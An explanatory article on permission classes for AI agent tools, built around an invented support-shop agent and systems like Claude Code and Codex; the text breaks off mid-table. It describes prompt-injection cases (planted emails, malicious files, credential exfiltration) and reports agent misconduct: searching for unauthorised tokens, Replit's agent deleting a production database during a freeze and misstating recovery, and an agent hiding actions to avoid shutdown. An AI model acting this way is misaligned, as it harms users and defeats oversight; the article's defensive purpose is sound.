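# Permission classes for AI agent tools: automatic, human-approved and forbidden actions, and how to audit them

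## How an AI agent uses tools and where permission is checked

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run at the model's request, such as reading a file, running a shell command or making a payment. Each request to run a tool is a tool call. Organisations that run agents assign each tool, or each kind of call, to a permission class, which determines whether the software runs the call automatically, waits for a person's approval or refuses it.

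Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Because no one scripts these steps in advance, the people who write permission rules have to decide about tool calls that no one has seen yet.

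Take an invented online shop that runs a customer-support agent. The agent reads customers' messages and has eight tools.

| Tool of the invented agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| search_help_articles | Finds passages in the shop's public help pages |
| read_customer_record | Returns a customer's name, address, orders and past messages |
| draft_reply | Saves a proposed answer inside the ticket, where staff can read it |
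| send_email | Sends a message to an address that the model supplies |
| issue_refund | Pays money back for an order |
| run_database_query | Runs a query that the model has written against the shop's database |
| delete_customer_record | Removes a customer's record |
| edit_permissions | Changes what a staff account or an agent account may do |

Most people who write to this invented shop are strangers, and the model receives their messages in the same stream of text as the shop's instructions.

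### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message goes first to the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses that word for all the software that turns a model into a working agent. The part that matters for permissions receives the model's tool calls, checks them and runs them. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of the eight tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes, but not the tool's code, which the model never receives.

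The model first requests read_customer_record and finds the order. Then it produces something like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_31",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order": "58213", "amount": 40.00 }
}
```

At this point the model has only written structured text, and no money has moved. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model runs nothing on its own. The three fields follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*: an identifier, the tool's name and an object that holds the arguments.

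The harness now has the request and controls what happens to it. It can check that the tool exists and that the model has included every required argument, then compare the call with the shop's permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a call passes through several documented steps, each of which can decide whether the call runs or pass it to the next step.

If the call passes, the harness runs the tool. The tool needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that shows another system which account a program is acting for. In the invented shop, issue_refund sends the payment provider a key, an order number and an amount. The provider's software checks whether the account behind the key may issue refunds. It does not receive the conversation, so it cannot check whether the refund is sensible. The credential also limits what the tool can do, whatever the tool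 is called. A refund tool that holds the shop's master payment key can do everything that key allows, and only the tool's own code restricts it to refunds.

Finally, the harness puts the outcome in a result with the same identifier, adds it to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. If the payment failed, the result includes an error flag and a message, and the model can correct the arguments and try again. The loop repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, usually its answer to the customer. The harness can return refusals the same way. When a Claude Code user rejects a call and types a comment, the software passes the comment to the model as the reason. This kind of refusal stops one call without ending the task, and the model may next request a different action that achieves the same result.

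Some tools bypass the organisation's harness. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and a few other tools on its own servers, and the work is usually finished before the organisation's application receives any record of it. The organisation gives permission when it enables the tool, and its harness usually cannot stop a particular search after that.

### Sandboxes, subagents and outside tools

Larger systems add parts to this loop, and each part changes where permission can be checked. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files, lets it write inside the project folder and blocks network access unless someone allows it. A sandbox can restrict access that rules on single tools miss. For example, Claude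 Code can open a file with its built-in reading tool or with a shell command, and the University of Vermont's advice on the product warns that a control on one of these paths does not automatically cover the other. The invented shop has the same problem, since run_database_query may return the same data as read_customer_record.

A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the work. In the subagent's conversation, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised even if no user requested it. If the invented support agent told a subagent to refund twelve orders, a permission check limited to the subagent's conversation would find a clear instruction to do so.

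The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic created it and has since donated it to the Linux Foundation. With MCP, an organisation can attach a tool that someone else wrote and hosts, and the host can change how the tool behaves after the organisation has approved it. A tool that is not itself malicious can still return malicious text. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware check and then loads a document containing malicious instructions into the model's input. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads.

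### Four reasons for a dangerous call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about an automated reviewer of tool calls, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error in the middle of a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work, without asking for access. Overeagerness is hard to spot because nothing in the agent's reasoning is hostile and each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

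An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect. In Anthropic's example, an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy and makes a change that it believes is harmless but that affects other people.

Prompt injection is the third reason. An agent searching a user's inbox may read an email containing instructions to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model may comply. The invented support agent reads mail from strangers and can call send_email, so an attacker needs no special access to the shop.

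The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. At the time of its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, and it offered no case from its log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an example of such conduct, in which an agent misrepresents its actions to avoid shutdown. In the invented shop, an agent might use edit_permissions to keep access that staff had planned to withdraw, then report the change as routine maintenance. Anthropic has since announced an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems, so its earlier remark is weak evidence about later models.

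Anthropic attributes three other entries in its log to overeagerness: deleted code branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. These entries come from work that programmers inside one company gave the agent in good faith. Prompt injection probably accounts for a larger share of incidents with public-facing agents.

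The list also leaves out misuse by the person instructing the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent understands the request, does only what was asked, and deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. This omission matters a good deal for a support agent, because the person typing is usually a customer, and some customers want refunds that the shop does not owe them.

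A check on the tool call itself works even if nobody knows why the agent made the call. A harness can block an agent from forwarding ten messages to an unknown address whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or an agent doing more than it was asked.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Instead of using such a check, the invented shop could write into the agent's instructions that refunds above $100 need staff approval. The model would usually comply, but it might treat two $60 refunds on one order as separate small refunds. It might also lose track of the rule in a long exchange, or believe a customer who writes that a manager has already lifted the limit.

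The weakness arises because any text a language model reads can steer what it does next. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an old problem in ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Many security holes come from mixing up the two, and the distinction is even less clear in a language model.

Training greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its own model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted them to the model's responses. These results are good if accurate, but an attacker can send a hundred messages to a public support address.

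In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the user supplied the instruction. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Blocking outgoing traffic, or restricting file access so the model couldn't read the credentials, would have stopped the attack.

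Code in the harness, by contrast, compares the number in the amount field with 100 and stops the call if the number is larger. The customer's story about the manager doesn't affect the comparison. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, while written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. This distinction is easy to lose because people often count the written instructions as part of the harness. Anthropic does this too. One of its examples of what a harness might do is to tell the model never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. If that instruction is only in the prompt, the software doesn't enforce it.

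The connected system can also check permission. The two refunds of $60 would each pass a harness rule that applies to one call at a time, but a limit at the payment provider on total refunds per order would stop the second. That limit would still apply if the harness had a bug.

Checks of this kind test only what someone wrote them to test, so they can miss other problems. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check on whose key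 the request carried.

### Least privilege

How much damage an agent can do when a check fails depends on what it has access to. The principle of least privilege limits that access. Its standard statement, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975; page reproduced in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles*, 2017), is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the harm from an accident and reduces the number of programs that someone has to examine when a privilege is misused.

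The same paper calls for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. It also advises designers to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk with a hypothetical agent, very similar to the invented one, that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds another firm's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on the stored permission, the attacker reaches account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

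In the invented shop, least privilege would mean a separate credential for each tool. The credential for read_customer_record could open only the record of the customer whose ticket the agent is handling, and the refund credential could only issue refunds. Least privilege also applies to the list of tools, because the shop needs no permission rule for a tool the agent doesn't have.

It is hard to know in advance what an agent's job will require. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about programs whose tasks their designers knew, but an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written access lists soon stop matching what the agent needs. They propose creating a short-lived agent for each task, giving it only the data that the task needs and discarding it afterwards. This helps less with actions than with data, because the shop cannot know when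 a ticket opens whether it will end in a help article or a refund. The support agent therefore has more power than most tickets require, and the shop has to control the use of that power one call at a time.

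## The three permission classes and how a rule is applied

The three permission classes are automatic, human-approved and forbidden.

The harness runs an automatic call without asking anyone. It may still log the call, and the connected system may still reject it.

The harness holds a call in the human-approved class until a person approves or rejects it. The approval covers only that call with those exact arguments. For example, if a shop supervisor approves a $40 refund on order 58213, the agent needs a new approval to refund $45 on the same order.

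The harness blocks a forbidden call, and nobody can approve it by answering a prompt. To get the action done, someone with authority over the rules has to change them or do the job without the agent.

People can move a call between classes without fully realising it. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, it offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, this answer saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project, so approving one command this way makes similar commands automatic. To keep its classes fixed, an organisation has to control who can write rules. Claude Code has a setting that lets administrators make their own rules the only ones that apply.

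### What "forbidden" does not mean

Forbidding a call differs from hiding the tool, and Claude Code can do both. A deny rule that contains only a tool's name removes the tool from the model's input. A deny rule for a pattern, such as shell commands that begin with rm (the command that deletes files), leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. Hiding a tool prevents some wasted attempts, but it also leaves no refused calls in the log to learn from. Hiding is also a weak barrier, because a model can still produce the tool's name from earlier input or by guessing. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that separates the two. An organisation can shorten the list of tools shown to the model, but the permission check is still what stops a call.

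Withholding a credential stops an action at the connected system, whichever tool the agent tries, while a deny rule stops only the calls that match it. If the invented shop forbids delete_customer_record but gives run_database_query a credential that can delete rows, the agent can still delete customer records. Anthropic similarly warns that a rule against writing to a folder blocks Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but a script that the agent runs can still write there. Withholding the credential is better when the agent never needs the access it gives. The forbidden class is for cases where other, legitimate calls need the same credential.

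A written instruction not to act is the weakest of the three, and a case from July 2025 shows how it fails. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted his live production database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to production systems. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the tool not to change any code without permission. The agent also disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

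In effect, Lemkin had required human approval for changes in general and forbidden them during the freeze. But the accounts describe both rules as instructions to the agent, and none mentions software that checked the agent's commands against either rule. Since the deletion command ran, there was probably no such check, or it didn't cover that command.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". He announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to their code. Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach, so it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

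Most of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" deserves little weight. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data.

### How Claude Code decides a call

Claude Code has one of the more fully documented rule engines. In the version that developers build into their own applications, a call passes through six steps, which Anthropic lists in this order:

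1. **Hooks.** A hook is a program that the organisation writes and that Claude Code runs before the tool. It can refuse the call or pass it on. Even if the hook approves the call, the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** If one matches, Claude Code refuses the call.
3. **Ask rules.** If one matches, the call goes straight to the callback in step 6.
4. **Permission mode.** This is a general setting for the session. The mode called bypassPermissions approves almost everything that gets this far. The mode called acceptEdits approves file edits and a few file commands inside the project folder. The default mode leaves the call to the next step.
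5. **Allow rules.** If one matches, the tool runs. Some calls also pass here without any rule, such as reading a file in the working folder.
6. **Callback.** This is a function in the developer's application that receives every call still undecided. Typically it shows the call to a person and returns the answer.

The callback comes last, so it never receives a call that an earlier step has approved. If a developer puts a safety check in the callback and also writes an allow rule for the same tool, the check won't run for that tool. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, which also runs for calls that an allow rule would approve.

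Allow rules only add permissions, so treating the allow list as a limit is another mistake. If a developer allows only the file-reading tool and sets the mode to bypassPermissions, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files, because the mode approves everything else. Only a deny rule or a hook would block those tools.

No mode automatically approves certain actions, such as deleting the user's whole home folder, though a user can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic also documents an exception to deny rules. A user can install a mod, an extension that returns its own decision after the hooks have run. On a machine without centrally managed settings or a business login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

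When Claude Code runs without an interactive user, recent versions start in the default mode unless someone has chosen another. Anthropic explains that such a run refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's callback approves it, so human-approved calls are effectively forbidden when none of these does. A stricter mode, dontAsk, refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user and doesn't consult the callback.

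This is safe, but the agent may leave a job half done. Jin and colleagues discuss an agent that a scheduler starts every night to write a digest. If the agent meets a refusal, runs out of steps or omits a required final status line, the run ends with an explicit failure, and the scheduler can try again or alert someone. The alternative is to keep the call waiting. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that pauses the agent and sends the request to the user's Telegram chat or a web page. Each request has its own identifier, so several agents can wait at once and each answer reaches the right one. For the invented shop, waiting makes sense for a refund because it is just as useful at nine o'clock.

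### When two rules match the same call

Consider a case from Anthropic's documentation. The program aws controls an organisation's account at Amazon's cloud service, and the command `aws s3 ls` merely lists what is stored there. Someone has written two rules:

```
deny:   Bash(aws *)
allow:  Bash(aws s3 ls)
```

Bash is the shell tool, and the asterisk stands for any text. The agent requests `aws s3 ls`, which matches both rules.

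Even if a hook approves the call, Claude Code still checks the deny rules, finds that `aws *` matches and refuses the call. It never reaches the allow rule, which gets no priority for being narrower. Changing the mode to bypassPermissions makes no difference, because the mode is also checked after the deny rules. If the broad rule were an ask rule, the call would go to a person despite the allow rule. To make the exception work, someone has to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones that leave out the listing command.

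Agentao would treat the same pair of rules differently. Jin and colleagues define the decision as a function of the tool, the arguments, the current state of the run and the policy. The function returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY, which correspond to the automatic, human-approved and forbidden classes. Each rule has an outcome and three tests, one each for the tool's name, the arguments and the state. A rule matches when the call passes all three tests.

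The function first returns DENY if the action is on a fixed list of unsafe actions, if the session is read-only and the tool isn't, or if a deny rule written for this run matches. Otherwise, it reads the organisation's rules from top to bottom and returns the outcome of the first one that matches. If none match, it does the same with the permission mode's rules. If there is still no match, it returns PROMPT for a tool whose developer has marked it as needing confirmation, and ALLOW for any other.

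So when both aws rules are among the organisation's own, Agentao runs the command if the allow rule is higher in the list and refuses it if the deny rule is higher.

A third method is to number the rules by priority. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's CUGA agent, which applies the highest-priority policy when several approval policies match.

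List order and priority numbers make exceptions easy to write, but they also make it easy to allow a forbidden action by accident, because one broad allow rule in the wrong place overrides every deny rule below it. With deny first, the typical mistake is an allow rule that has no effect. If a manager at the invented shop adds such a rule for delivery-status queries, the agent fails at the first query and somebody fixes the rules. A misplaced rule that opens the whole database is harder to notice, because everything appears to work. Deny first therefore seems clearly better for the forbidden class. Agentao gets part of this benefit from its deny rules for a single run, which no other rule can override.

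Putting rules in the right order doesn't help if a rule tests the wrong thing. One of Agentao's illustrations is a support agent, much like the invented one, with separate tools for drafting and sending a reply. The sample policy lets the agent send if the call's confidence value is at least 0.9. But the model supplies that value as an argument, so a model under an attacker's influence can write 0.95 to pass the check. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how accurately their system enforces permissions.

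### Two classes in SemaClaw, two settings in Codex

SemaClaw uses only two classes. Tools that come with the framework, such as those for searching memory or passing tasks between agents, run automatically. External tools need the user's consent for each call by default. These include file operations, calls to outside services and anything the user has installed. Zhu and colleagues describe no class of calls that the user cannot approve. That may be tolerable for a personal agent, whose user owns most of what it could damage. An employee at the invented shop doesn't own the customer records, but in a two-class system could delete any of them by carelessly approving a call.

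Zhu and colleagues justify the automatic class by arguing that the built-in tools can't affect anything outside the agent's own environment. But their list of built-in tools includes one that delivers outgoing messages. Under this policy, a send_email tool would need consent if it were installed, but not if it were built in.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different design for Codex, the company's coding agent. As of June 2026, Codex had two separate settings. The sandbox mode limits what a command can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI lists three common policies: "untrusted" asks before any command outside a trusted set, "on-request" asks when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox, and "never" doesn't ask. The two settings combine like this:

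| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| read-only | on-request | Codex reads files. It asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network. |
| workspace-write | on-request | Codex also edits and runs commands in the project folder. It asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network. |
| read-only | never | Codex can only read, and it asks nothing. |
| danger-full-access | never | Everything runs, with no sandbox and no questions. |

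Here the class depends much more on where an action reaches than on which tool performs it. Calls inside the sandbox are automatic, while calls outside it need human approval, or are blocked if the policy is "never". The operating system enforces the sandbox on whatever the agent starts, so this also covers the script that gets around Claude Code's rule about a folder. By default, Claude Code runs a sandboxed shell command without a prompt even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool, but a narrower ask rule, such as one for publishing code, still produces a prompt.

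The last two rows of the table share the policy "never" but are otherwise opposites. Claude Code's dontAsk mode has almost the same name, but it blocks any action that would have needed approval. An administrator who switches from one product to the other and assumes that "never ask" means "block" could give an agent full access by mistake.

A sandbox would help the invented support agent less, because its risky actions happen at the payment provider and the mail server, which it has to be able to reach. Codex partly addresses tools of this kind by always asking for approval before it calls an outside tool whose author has labelled it destructive, even if the author has also labelled it read-only. This rule doesn't cover destructive tools that have no label.

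### Tools that no rule mentions

If a model requests a tool that doesn't exist, the harness can only return an error. A working tool that has no rule is a harder case. This happens easily with MCP, because whoever runs an outside server can add a tool after the organisation has finished its rules.

The systems differ in how they handle an external tool that nobody has written a rule for. SemaClaw asks the user because the tool is external. Claude Code keeps the tool available and passes the call through the remaining steps. In the default mode it then usually prompts a person, in dontAsk mode it refuses the call, and in bypassPermissions mode it runs the tool. Agentao runs the tool unless a rule of the permission mode catches it or the tool's developer has marked it as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues write that unknown tools "fail closed", meaning that the harness refuses them, but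 under the published procedure this applies only to tools missing from the register, not to registered tools that everyone forgot. CUGA pauses only for tools that match an approval policy, so a tool without one presumably runs.

The sensible default is to ask for approval when someone is available to answer and to refuse otherwise. Saltzer and Schroeder made the general argument in 1975, advising designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Users complain when a forgotten permission blocks them, but an attacker may be the first to notice a forgotten exclusion, because it leaves access open.

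Claude Code applies this reasoning to wildcards. It accepts a deny rule that covers all MCP tools but ignores an allow rule that broad. An allow rule with a wildcard must name a server. Even so, a rule that allows every tool on the GitHub server whose name begins with `get_` will also allow any tool with such a name that the server's owner adds later, whatever it does. Claude Code also treats rules differently depending on where they come from. If a downloaded project has its own settings file, the file's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict, but its allow rules apply only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

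### Are three classes enough?

Organisations often want something between the classes, commonly to let the agent act and tell someone afterwards. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode works like this for programmers who would rather look through the changes later than approve each one. When the call is made, this is the automatic class with a promise of later review, so it suits only actions that someone can undo. At launch, for example, Codex recommends automatic editing for folders under version control, where the user can restore an earlier state, and read-only access for other folders. The invented shop could let the agent issue small refunds and review them later if it accepts that it won't get all of the money back.

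Some actions seem to need approval from two people. The invented shop might want two managers to agree before anyone changes a staff account. A careless or deceived approver could then do less harm, though the second approver may simply trust the first. A developer can support this without a fourth class by writing a callback that returns "yes" only after two different people have agreed, because the harness needs only one final answer.

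A propose-only tool lets the agent prepare an action that a person then carries out. Examples are the invented draft_reply and Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent explores and writes a plan but normally can't edit the source files. With draft_reply, drafting is automatic and the agent is forbidden to send. The supervisor can rewrite the draft and sends it from her own account, whereas if she approves a send_email call, the harness sends exactly what the model wrote.

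Plan mode is propose-only until the user accepts the plan. One option Anthropic then offers is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode, where a model reviews later actions instead of the user. That one approval replaces many separate ones, and the user gives it before the agent has written the tool calls.

All these arrangements still run, hold or refuse a call. They also specify who answers an approval request, how many people must agree, who is told later and which tools exist. An organisation should record these details as settings on the three classes rather than as extra classes, because a longer list would mostly give people more ways to misclassify a tool.

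### Why the harness decides at every call

Sorting the tools only once, at start-up, is risky, though it would take less work. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with its hypothetical support agent, whose stored permission an attacker inherited. There are also more ordinary reasons not to sort the tools only once.

When an agent starts up, nobody knows what arguments its tool calls will have. CUGA checks the user's request first and the agent's tool calls later. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, the first check blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. They then simulate a rephrased request that gets past this check. The agent writes code to drop a database, and CUGA scans the code for the tools it would call and pauses the run until a person confirms. The demonstration shows how the later check works but not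 how reliable it is, because the researchers staged it themselves and their benchmarks count completed tasks, not harmful calls caught.

Circumstances may also change during a session. If a code freeze begins while an agent is in the middle of a task, a harness that reads its rules only at start-up won't enforce it. In Claude Code, a rule added while the agent is working takes effect with the next tool call.

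Even in the short time between a permission check and the action it allows, a link in a file path may change to point somewhere else. When a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it therefore confirms that the path still leads to the location the check approved.

A harness can still remember a person's decision. A saved rule is safe enough if the harness checks it against every new call, because someone can withdraw the rule and a deny rule can override it. Problems arise when software instead stores a verdict such as "this agent may use the database" and stops checking what the agent does there. Agentao's design requires the log to contain a permission decision, a start and an end, in that order, for every call that runs, so a call that skipped the check would appear as a start with no decision before it.

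## What decides the class of a tool

A tool's class should depend on how much harm one wrong call could do, how likely such a call is, and whether a reviewer would recognise it. The tool's name and everyday use are poor guides to all three.

### Six criteria

Reversibility is the usual place to start, because a mistake that someone can undo does less harm. But people can often undo a change without undoing its consequences. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) reports that two people who rated tools by risk disagreed about one that edits calendar events. Anyone can move an event back, but if it was a legal deadline, somebody may already have missed it. Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. If delete_customer_record at the invented shop moves records to a bin that empties after 30 days, a customer who orders once a year won't notice a mistaken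 deletion before the record is gone.

An effect outside the agent's workspace is harder to contain than one inside it. The workspace is the files, drafts and records that only the organisation sees, so draft_reply stays inside it and send_email doesn't. Opening a web page is harder to classify because it sends a request to someone else's server, even though it looks like reading. The address can contain anything the model wrote into it, such as a customer's phone number. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model label the same 80 tools. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the people rated it moderate. Ji and colleagues agree with the people because such a tool can help a phishing attack.

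The sensitivity of the data a tool returns affects its class even when the tool changes nothing. In the invented shop, read_customer_record returns past messages as well as orders and addresses. A customer may have mentioned an illness to explain a late return, and the tool would then return health information that nobody designed it to return. Because free-text fields can contain anything, it is unsafe to judge how sensitive a tool's data is from its list of fields.

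The shop should judge the possible loss by the largest call the tool accepts, not the typical one. Most refunds might be about $40, but if issue_refund accepts any amount, one call can pay out far more. Small refunds also add up, since 500 wrong refunds of $40 cost $20,000. The shop therefore also needs to know how much the agent could pay out before anyone noticed.

Who bears the loss can matter more than the amount of money lost. If the agent emails a customer's new address to a former partner who is looking for her, the shop may lose nothing, while the customer may be in danger. An organisation that counts only its own losses would let that email go out unchecked. A wrong refund is different because the shop risks its own money and can reasonably accept some losses.

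Finally, a tool that can weaken logging or permissions needs a stricter class than its immediate damage would justify, because it can disable the controls on every other tool. The risk is obvious for edit_permissions but less so for run_database_query. If the shop keeps the agent's log in the same database, a query that deletes old rows could erase the evidence of a wrong refund. An agent can do this kind of damage without any hostile purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

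### Labels for tools and the data they return

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, turns several of these criteria into labels that software can check. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what each part of the system may do. Every tool has five labels.

| Label | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | Whether the tool acts on the local machine, an outside service or a device such as a door lock |
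| Action | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | Whether it retrieves information, changes it or sets off something such as a payment |
| Sensitivity | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | How much harm the operation could do |
| Privacy | GENERAL, PERSONAL | Whether the result contains sensitive personal information |
| Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | Whether the result could contain malicious text |

The rules refer mainly to labels, so they also cover tools the organisation adds later, provided someone labels them. Each rule allows a call, denies it or requires the user's approval. If no rule matches, the call runs, so a dangerous tool mislabelled as harmless runs without approval.

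On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. This result depends on good labels, and people had checked the ones used in the test. In the exercise with 80 tools, the people and the model worked independently and agreed least about sensitivity. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for sensitivity and 1.00 for object. The lower agreement on sensitivity is a weakness because every rule in the published set uses that label.

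SEAgent also blocked two harmless tasks in which an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would unblock both tasks. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so that label conflicts with the paper's own instructions to treat anything published directly through public channels as unfiltered.

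Another of Ji and colleagues' rules blocks an email if the agent has already used a tool labelled both PERSONAL and HIGH. They give those labels to a tool that shows a shopper's saved Amazon addresses, so the invented shop's read_customer_record would probably get them too. The support agent could then never email a customer after opening that customer's record. The shop would have to change the rule from "deny" to "ask".

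### Risk levels and authorization variables

Iyer and Babu rate tools on a single scale of LOW, MED and HIGH. A LOW tool only reads, or affects nothing beyond the agent's own working state. A MED tool changes the user's data, but the change is reversible or does little damage. A HIGH tool does something that is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or transfers value. A tool that falls between two levels gets the higher one. They reason that a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

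The two schemes disagree about email:

| Action | Sensitivity in Ji and colleagues | Risk in Iyer and Babu |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email | HIGH | LOW |
| Send an email | MODERATE | HIGH |
| Delete an email | HIGH | HIGH |
| Transfer money | HIGH | HIGH |

Ji and colleagues told their labelling model to rate reading private data HIGH and gave sending email as an example of MODERATE. Iyer and Babu rate a tool by what it changes, and reading changes nothing. Leaking private data by email requires both reading it and sending it, so a check on either step can stop the leak. Checking the sending step usually requires fewer checks because an agent reads far more than it sends, but this works only if the organisation has found every tool that can send data out.

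Each MED or HIGH tool also has authorization variables, which are facts that must be on record before the agent can use the tool. Let *s* be the set of facts established so far, *R* the facts the tool needs in order to work, and *α* its authorization variables. The tool is admissible only when

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s,

that is, when *s* contains everything in both other sets. For a refund in the invented shop, *R* could be {order_number} and *α* could be {refund_confirmed}. Once the agent has opened the customer's record, it has the order number and the refund tool would work, but the harness keeps the tool hidden. The tool appears only after a supervisor confirms the refund.

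The protection therefore depends on who can add a fact to *s*. Iyer and Babu let only trusted steps add authorization variables, such as a confirmation by the user or a check by the system, and never text from an email or web page. They tested 240 attacks in which planted instructions told the agent to use a dangerous tool. None succeeded under this rule, but 25% did when the planted text could write the authorization variable. The exact figure means little outside the test, because 20 of the 80 tasks that Iyer and Babu wrote contained a dangerous shortcut. They haven't tried the method on anyone else's benchmark.

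Iyer and Babu's own list of tools shows how easy it is to choose a poor authorization step. In it, reading an email sets deletion_approved, the variable for deleting that email. They explain that such facts come from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user, not from the email's text. But metadata can show who sent an email, not whether anyone wants it deleted.

In the shop's case, the refund tool is human-approved if only a supervisor can set refund_confirmed. If software sets it after the courier reports a returned parcel, the tool is automatic with a condition. Either way, the variable doesn't indicate whether the amount is right, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorized tool.

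The system also uses the risk levels to choose between plans. A plan's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where LOW counts 0, MED 1 and HIGH 4, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. At the default of λ = 2, the risk of one HIGH tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the system will choose a much longer plan to avoid it. The weights express an order of preference rather than an estimate of loss, so they can't show whether a particular approval is worth a supervisor's time.

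### Labels from the tool's own author

An organisation that connects many outside tools may be tempted to use the labels that come with them. The Model Context Protocol has included labels of this kind since its revision of March 2025. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describe them as a way for servers to state how their tools behave. The Model Context Protocol (2026) gives each one a default value, listed here as of March 2026:

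| Annotation | If true | Default |
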